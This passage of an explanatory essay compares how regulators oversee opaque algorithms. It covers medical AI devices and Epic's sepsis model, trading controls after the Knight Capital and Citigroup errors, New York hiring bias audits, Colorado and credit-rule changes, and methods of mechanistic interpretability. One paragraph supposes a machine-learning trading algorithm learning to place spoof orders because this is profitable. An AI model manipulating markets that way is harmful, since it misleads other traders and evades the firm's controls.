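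Accuracy is also a better guide to benefit for some diseases than for others. Abràmoff and colleagues write that there is widespread evidence that early detection works for retinopathy, but not yet for glaucoma or macular degeneration. An accurate glaucoma detector might therefore pass an FDA review based on sensitivity and specificity without anyone knowing whether screening with it saves sight.

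Recalls give a rough idea of what reviewers miss. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had been recalled, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That recall rate is hard to interpret, because a recall may concern a faulty cable or a software bug instead of the model's predictions, and a device that misses 15% of tumours, at the rate stated on its label, would not be recalled for doing so.

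### The Epic sepsis model

One well-known failure of a medical prediction model involved a model that the FDA had not reviewed. Epic, whose software manages patient records at many US hospitals, supplied them with a model that scores inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic kept the model proprietary, so hospitals could not fully inspect it or read an independent evaluation before they started using it.

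In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, while raising alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. The share of alerts that were correct was

$$\frac{2552-1709}{6971}=\frac{843}{6971}\approx12\%$$

They also calculated a 63% chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would have a higher score than one without, where guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported a figure between 76% and 83% in its documentation.

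The study covered one hospital system, and results elsewhere could be better or worse, but it is a fair illustration of what happens when a model is subject to neither kind of requirement. The doctors had no useful account of the model's reasoning, and no regulator had asked for a trial with preset thresholds in clinics the model's developers didn't control. The comparison that exposed the problem was simple, much like outcomes analysis at a bank, and did not require access to the model's internals. Hospitals could have made it before relying on the alerts.

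### Drugs of unknown mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical AI in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine's theories of how diseases and treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, so London considers careful testing a better guide than a plausible explanation. He argues that requiring a less accurate model because it is interpretable would harm patients. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable.

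The comparison with drugs is a much stronger argument for authorising IDx-DR than for authorising the typical AI device. As Abulibdeh and colleagues point out, a company with a new drug must provide substantial evidence that it works, typically from large randomised trials, while most AI devices need only be equivalent to an older device. Someone who accepts London's argument should want far more trials than the FDA now requires.

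Software is also less stable than a drug. An aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a new scanner or admits different patients. Without knowing which features a model uses, its makers can't easily predict which changes will matter, so they need repeated local tests like the one in Michigan. This is compatible with London's position.

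*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods can't justify trust in an individual result, and that thorough validation protects patients better. It discusses heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model. A map may highlight a patch of lung without showing whether the model responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or an image artefact. A doctor who sees the right area highlighted is likely to assume that the model noticed what she would have noticed. The paper accepts that explanations can help developers find faults in a model as a whole.

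That last use can be decisive, as a project on pneumonia shows. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a simpler model of readable rules, trained on the same records, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. Rich Caruana, who worked on the network, and his colleagues wrote in 2015 that the team decided not to use it because it had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody could see.

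More testing on past records would not have exposed this fault, because the prediction about asthma was correct for patients who received intensive care. A prospective trial could have exposed it, but only by sending home patients who had both asthma and pneumonia.

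## Algorithmic trading controls under MiFID II

EU law requires firms to test trading algorithms, but it relies more on limits that contain the damage when an algorithm goes wrong. The FDA, by contrast, judges most devices on tests completed before sale. The main EU rules are in Article 17 of MiFID II, the 2014 directive on financial markets, and in the 2017 regulation mentioned earlier. That regulation is a technical standard that has applied since January 2018. The UK kept its own version of the rules after leaving the EU.

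The rules cover both simple and complex algorithms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, classifies trading as algorithmic if a computer sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). This applies even if a trader approves the order before it goes out.

### From testing to the kill switch

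Suppose a firm builds an algorithm that carries out clients' orders by splitting them into many small purchases. Its compliance staff need only a general understanding of how the algorithm works. But *General Organisational Requirements* also requires them to have the skill to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders.

The firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live trading systems. The tests should show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. Someone chosen by senior management then authorises its use. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm sets limits on the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes and the number of trading venues it uses.

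Every order then has to pass automatic pre-trade controls. A price collar blocks orders outside a set price range, and size limits block unusually large orders. A message limit keeps the algorithm from sending an exchange too many orders and cancellations. A throttle disables the algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm can let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have checked it and a designated person has approved it.

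During trading hours, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch the algorithm. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. If something goes wrong, the firm can cancel its orders with the kill functionality described earlier, but that doesn't stop the algorithm from sending new ones. The firm therefore also needs a way to shut down the algorithm without disrupting the market.

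Once a year, the firm's risk managers write a report validating its algorithms and controls, and senior management has to approve it. The firm also runs stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

Under Article 17 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), supervisors can require a firm to describe the nature of its trading strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and its testing, though they don't approve each algorithm in advance. The firm could describe the algorithm above by saying that it buys gradually to avoid moving the price, and would not have to explain why the algorithm bought 100 shares at 10:42.

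### What each control saves

Now suppose a client wants 10,000 shares at €20 each. The algorithm buys 100 shares at a time, so it should stop after 100 purchases. Because of a bug, it doesn't register that the order is complete and goes on buying, 50 times a second. The firm later sells the unwanted shares at a loss of 2%. Each purchase costs €2,000, so

$$\text{loss}=€2{,}000\times50\times t\times0.02=€2{,}000\times t$$

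where *t* is the number of seconds before the algorithm stops.

A maximum order value of €50,000 has no effect here, because each order is far below it. A price collar helps only once the purchases have pushed the price outside its range. The other controls help much more.

| Controls in place | Time to stop | Shares bought in error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and staff take 45 minutes to stop it | 2,700 seconds | €270 million | €5.4 million |
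| Alert after 5 seconds, shutdown by the trader 60 seconds later | 65 seconds | €6.5 million | €130,000 |
| The same, plus a limit of 20 orders a second | 65 seconds | €2.6 million | €52,000 |
| The same, plus a throttle after 300 purchases | 10 seconds | €400,000 | €8,000 |
| Automatic check of total purchases against the client's order | Immediate | None | None |

If the trader takes ten minutes to react instead of one, the loss in the third row rises from €52,000 to €484,000. The throttle counts purchases, so it caps the loss at €8,000 however fast the algorithm trades and whether or not anyone is watching. ESMA expects firms to make the check in the last row, partly to catch loops like this one.

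All of these controls can work without anyone finding the bug, but the firm needs to know how the algorithm normally behaves before it can choose the limits. For example, a throttle set at 300 purchases would also interrupt a legitimate order for 40,000 shares.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A similar fault cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the cause in its enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

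Knight's system for sending orders to the market still contained old code called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest the code. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to remove the old code at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

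When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer counted completed trades. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Within 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

Understanding the new software better would probably not have prevented this, since it worked correctly on the seven servers that had it. As with JPMorgan's spreadsheet, the firm was running something different from what its staff had designed. A second technician could have found the mistake by comparing the servers, and a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Compliance staff with a general understanding of the system would have been unlikely to notice either problem.

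An automatic limit would have contained the loss. The unwanted positions went into an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop its orders. On average, the positions grew by

$$\frac{\$3.5\text{ billion}+\$3.15\text{ billion}}{2{,}700\text{ seconds}}\approx\$2.5\text{ million per second}$$

so an automatic stop would have acted within about a second. If the losses were proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000, plus something for orders already on their way to the market.

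Knight relied on people instead. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that didn't display the limits. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Understanding the fault would have helped at that point, but the team was looking for it while the firm lost about $10 million a minute. Shutting the system down first would have given the team time to find the fault.

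Since 2011, US rules had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. The SEC found that Knight had broken those rules, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the finding.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Citigroup had many more controls than Knight when one of its London traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022. The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of their value, creating an order worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the order's true value, but a data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58 million, the figure the trader expected.

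The system showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Hard blocks, which a trader can't override, stopped $248 billion of the order, and another $7 billion failed because of missing data and closed markets. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, whose controls suspended most of it during execution. The algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order, just under 14 minutes after selling began. One broad index of European shares briefly fell more than 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

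From 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of an order, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such block. If it had had one, the system would have cancelled the whole order.

The algorithm worked as designed, so a better explanation of it wouldn't have helped. Its design limited the harm because it was meant to spread the sales over the rest of the day. It had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received when the trader cancelled the order.

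The team that usually monitored such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about large orders but didn't pass them on. It also phoned other desks to find out why the market was falling. Another team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

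The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that Citigroup had plenty of warning. In 2020 its internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode warnings. In May 2021 one of its systems sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all. Engineers had earlier switched off a duplicate check, and a software bug had also disabled other controls. Citigroup's monitoring staff did not notice the problem because the disabled control no longer sent them notifications. The exchange discovered it instead. A firm therefore has to test its controls regularly, because a control that sends no notifications may be broken.

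### What regulators found in 2025

The market drop of May 2022 led ESMA and national supervisors to check pre-trade controls across the EU (ESMA, 2024). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had such controls but set them up and governed them in different ways that were "not always robust".

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders effectively, and some had only a weak understanding of how the controls worked. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some of these firms didn't understand well how the algorithms had been developed. According to the FCA's *Information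 on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

These firms seem to have found it easier to install limits than to make sure compliance staff understood the algorithms. The sample is small, though, and the FCA started from the firms' own assessments of their compliance. The FCA didn't report how often the algorithms malfunctioned, so its review doesn't show whether firms with better-informed compliance staff had fewer malfunctions.

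### Machine learning and recent rule changes

Neither MiFID II nor the technical standard specifically addresses AI. In a non-binding briefing from February 2026, ESMA infers from the duty of general understanding that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA doesn't say how detailed the explanation must be. Since the technical standard requires only a general understanding, a firm could probably comply by describing a neural network's purpose, inputs, training and tested limits.

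ESMA's advice on retraining may matter more in practice. Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt them to consider retesting. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. A firm that retrains its algorithm every night therefore can't rely indefinitely on old tests.

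Some firms use neural networks or generative AI only to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders. ESMA wants these firms to account for the risk of bad signals when they set their limits. It also recommends making warnings harder to dismiss, such as by making the trader re-enter the order's details, which might have stopped the Citigroup trader. The AI Act does not currently classify AI trading as high-risk, so the Act's requirement to make outputs interpretable doesn't apply.

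Recent UK rule changes have been minor. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation) (Organisational Requirements) Instrument 2025* amended the article on annual validation from 23 October 2025, while the FCA was moving related rules into its Handbook. The FCA has since proposed moving the companion standard for trading venues there too, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

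### Where limits work and where they don't

Unlike the compensating controls in banking, trading limits apply to every algorithm, however well the firm understands it. The limits work because a computer can calculate an order's exposure before it leaves the firm, by multiplying price by quantity. Mistakes also show up quickly, because an exchange reports a trade almost at once, whereas a mortgage lender may wait years for a default. The firm can also stop the algorithm, because its orders must pass through systems the firm controls.

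Limits on size and speed are much less useful against market manipulation. An algorithm can stay within these limits while placing orders that it cancels before anyone can trade with them, which gives other traders a false impression of demand. A machine-learning algorithm might learn to do this because it is profitable, even if nobody intended it. The technical standard requires firms to run automated surveillance for manipulation, but the alerts may arrive as late as the next trading day. Staff then have to work out why the algorithm placed those orders, and a general understanding of how it operates may not be enough.

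## Bias audits in place of explanations

Discrimination in hiring often shows up only across many decisions, whereas a trading firm can check the size of an order before sending it. A bias audit resembles a bank's outcomes analysis, but it tests statistically whether a model's results differ between groups of people. The auditor needs the model's outputs and the applicants' race and sex, but not an understanding of how the model works.

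### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and has enforced them since July 2023.

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give candidates a score, category, ranking or recommendation. A computer must have at least partly determined the inputs and their weights, so a scorecard designed entirely by people falls outside the law. The employer must also rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same CV-screening network, and only the one that relied on it more heavily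 would need an audit.

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a job with or a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. For a tool that selects people, the auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

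The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission.

The employer must publish the ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group and the number whose race or sex is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It doesn't have to tell candidates why they were rejected. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

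The law sets no minimum ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that an employer whose audit reveals a disparity has no duty under this law to act on it. People usually judge the results by the four-fifths rule in federal employment guidelines, under which federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (text reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, 2022).

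### How an impact ratio of 0.70 can change

Suppose a tool selects 40% of the applicants in group A and 28% of those in group B. The impact ratio for group B is

$$\frac{0.28}{0.40}=0.70$$

which is below 0.8. If each group had only 50 applicants, the tool selected 20 from group A and 14 from group B. Three more selections from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.85. In fact, if a tool gave everyone in both groups the same 40% chance, samples this small would still produce a ratio below 0.8 more than a third of the time.

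A significance test takes sample size into account. With *n* applicants in each group and an overall selection rate of 34%,

$$z=\frac{0.40-0.28}{\sqrt{0.34\times0.66\times\left(\frac1n+\frac1n\right)}}$$

The usual threshold for *z* is 1.96. With 50 applicants in each group, *z* is 1.27 and chance could easily explain the gap, but with 500 in each, *z* is 4.0 and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The city's rules don't require this test. The sample audit in the rules includes 17 Native American women. The tool selected 7 of them, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

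The ratio also depends on which applicants' data the auditor combines. The rules let a vendor combine data from several employers and jobs, which can hide a gap or create one.

| Data in the audit | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vendor, sales job | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 0.70 |
| First vendor, driving job | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 0.91 |
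| First vendor, both jobs | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 0.90 |
| Second vendor, office job | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Second vendor, warehouse job | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Second vendor, both jobs | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 0.70 |

The first vendor's tool disadvantages group B in the sales job, but the combined figures don't show it. The second vendor's tool selects both groups at the same rate in each job. Its combined ratio is 0.70 only because most people in group B applied for the job that was harder to get.

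The first of these problems occurs in practice. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended some of the applicants. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, counting only statistically significant ratios below 0.8, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. Those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers recommend that auditors measure each position separately, which the city's guidance doesn't require.

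Applicants who don't state their race add more uncertainty. Suppose 100 people applied for the sales job without stating their race, in addition to the 500 known members of group B. If all 100 belonged to group B, its selection rate could be between 140 and 240 in 600. If group A's rate stayed at 40%, group B's impact ratio could then be between 0.58 and 1.00.

For tools that give scores, an impact ratio based on the median can miss a disparity at the cutoff employers use. Employers that use the CV-screening network described earlier invite people who score 70 or more. If the median is 50, and half the men and half the women score above it, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if 20% of the men and 10% of the women score 70 or more, employers invite women at half the rate of men.

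### How many employers complied

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer that posted no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool didn't count, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

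Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, because the maximum fine is about $547,500 a year and a poor ratio could help rejected applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more.

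A later and larger collection had worse results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published by early November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count because a single audit can contain more than a dozen ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Some auditors had used artificial test data, which the rules allow when real data are too scarce. At least one had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so they don't measure how the tool treats people. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city.

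In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had relied on complaints to find violations, but a rejected applicant may not know that an employer used a tool.

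The city agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. Its enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities.

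### Colorado's insurance law

Colorado regulates outcomes in insurance. Its 2021 law, SB 21-169, prohibits insurers from using outside data or algorithms that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Insurers must show the state's Division of Insurance how they test their data and tools, InsuranceNewsNet reports. The division began with life insurers, requiring them to set up internal controls that include testing for discrimination.

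In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft of the tests, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The Division's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* has separate sections for testing approvals, premiums and individual variables. Life insurers would have had to test every year for differences by race or ethnicity.

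Insurers often don't know their applicants' race, so the draft also has a section on estimating it. A standard method, known as Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname *s*, first name *f* and neighbourhood *g*. The probability that she belongs to group *r* is

$$P(r\mid s,f,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(f\mid r)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_q P(q\mid s)\,P(f\mid q)\,P(g\mid q)}$$

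where the sum in the denominator runs over all the groups. Take a simplified case with only two groups. Of the people with an applicant's surname, 40% are Black and 60% are white. Her first name is twice as common among Black people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she is Black are

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times2\times3=4$$

or four to one, which is a probability of 80%.

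The method can be useful for comparing large groups even though it is often wrong about individuals. But its errors tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose an insurer approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the estimated rates will be 76% and 64%, so a gap of 20 percentage points will look like 12.

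The American Council of Life Insurers called Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The state has not adopted the tests. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that until it does, life, car and health insurers don't have to describe any quantitative testing in their annual reports. Unfair discrimination is still banned, but insurers have no official way to measure it.

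Many states also review the models that insurers use to price car and home insurance. Regulators may ask for a rational explanation of why each variable should predict losses. Annual mileage is easy to justify, because people who drive more have more chances to crash. An insurer would struggle to explain why customers with a particular email provider should have more accidents, even if its data showed that they did.

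This review is closer to a bank's review of conceptual soundness than to a bias audit, and it finds different faults than an audit does. Only a comparison of outcomes would show that a variable with a good explanation still raises premiums for one racial group. The review can identify a variable that has no good explanation, which might reflect a chance pattern that disappears next year even if it affects every group equally. The review is much harder to apply to a neural network than to a simple pricing formula.

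### The retreat from outcome tests

Colorado also abandoned a broader law before it took effect. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and it called for annual impact assessments. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which removes both duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

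Colorado's replacement law relies on explanations. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares it to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A company that uses an automated system in an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan, must explain an unfavourable result and offer human review on request. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objects that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the AI company xAI is challenging it in court. LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI will file only once the state finishes writing its rules.

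Federal credit regulation moved in the same direction. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if a neutral policy disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender had a defence if the policy met a legitimate business need that couldn't reasonably be met in a less harmful way.

The CFPB removed this test, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that, under the new wording, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The regulation therefore no longer prohibits unintentional disparities. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that the duty to send adverse action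 notices is unchanged, so lenders must still give reasons for each refusal.

Suppose a lender's neural network approves 40% of white applicants and 28% of equally creditworthy Black applicants, because training led it to rely on a combination of inputs that correlates with race. Every refused applicant could still get a letter with accurate reasons. If nobody intended the disparity, the lender probably complies with the CFPB's new Regulation B, even if another model would be just as accurate and have a smaller gap. The lender could still be liable under some state laws or, for a home loan, the Fair Housing Act. A fair-housing group has asked a federal court to strike down the CFPB's new rule.

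Employment law may follow. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that federal guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, including those that contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, plans to rescind them. Employers could still be liable without the guidelines, as the law firm Constangy points out in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). New York's formula would survive because it is in the city's own rules. However, the city takes its racial categories from a federal report that the EEOC (2026) has proposed to abolish, so it might have to define them itself.

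### Why a fair ratio is not enough

The pymetrics study gives a good reason to audit outcomes. The games didn't overtly use race, and the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model, but comparing results across groups still revealed adverse impact. As with credit notices, an explanation of one rejection would not have shown the pattern.

An audit covers only the characteristics the law names. New York's law leaves out age and disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could still have perfect ratios for race and sex. The ratios also don't measure how well the tool identifies good candidates. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.00 in a large sample. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the law also leaves open whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If recruiters often overrule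 the tool, its ratio may differ a lot from the ratio for the people they interview.

An impact ratio also doesn't show what caused a gap, and the remedy depends on the cause. A ratio of 0.70 might arise in several ways. If the network learned from recruiters who favoured group A, the vendor should retrain it. If the employer requires a forklift licence that fewer people in group B have, the employer should consider whether the job needs one. If the auditor combined two jobs that attracted different applicants, the network may need no change. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which inputs the network relies on and what data the auditor used.

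Some researchers want to add that information to the audit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes examining individual decisions alongside the required ratios and sending suspicious ones to a person for review. The auditor would use data on protected characteristics only for the audit and keep it out of the hiring model. This could help find applicants whom a tool treated unfairly, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether a requirement such as the forklift licence was justified.

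## Legal understanding compared with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most of this research studies language models. None of the laws described so far clearly requires this kind of explanation. Lenders and bias auditors can do their checks without looking inside the model.

### Features, circuits and interventions

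*Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024) compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The network's weights are like machine code that a computer can run but a person can't easily read.

A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input, such as a reference to London. The pattern may involve one neuron (another name for the units described earlier) or many. A circuit is a group of connected components that perform a task together. In a language model, these components include attention heads, which move information from one word to another.

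For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has already appeared in the sentence.

To test such a claim, researchers change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as predicted. In activation patching, they first run the model on the original sentence and record its internal activity. They then run it on an altered sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John", but replace the activity of one component *k* with its recorded activity from the first run. The effect of the component is

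$$\Delta(k)=F(\text{altered run with }k\text{ replaced})-F(\text{altered run})$$

where *F* is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose *F* is 3 for the original sentence and −3 for the altered one. If replacing one head's activity raises *F* from −3 to 0, that head alone restores half of the difference.

Golgoon and colleagues list three tests for a whole circuit. The circuit should perform the task as well as the full network, include every component the network uses for the task, and include no component that the task doesn't need.

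### How much the explanations cover

Many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe as minimising

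$$L=\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Here *x* is the activity of the original network, *h* is a long list of possible features, and *x′* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from those features. The last term keeps most features at zero, so a few distinct ones account for each input. The difference between *x* and *x′* measures what the features leave unexplained.

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a related method called *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers replace parts of a model with more readable components trained to imitate them, then draw a graph of the steps by which this replacement model reaches an answer. Anthropic studied ten kinds of behaviour in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found, for instance, that the model plans some of its words well in advance. The company says the result shows part of what happens when the model responds. The graph also describes the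 replacement model, which could differ from the original, much as a SHAP or LIME explanation can. Researchers therefore have to check the graph's predictions by intervening on the original model.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues measured how well short written descriptions account for individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each piece of text to a few groups of neurons called experts. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the chosen experts. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strongly active neurons.

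AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of what each one does. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's real activity with the activity predicted from its description. For strong activity, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

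This is a good result for a description of a few sentences, but it applies to neurons one at a time. Knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how thousands of them together produce an answer, so the result doesn't mean that the researchers can explain 73% of the model's behaviour.

### The dispute over single neurons

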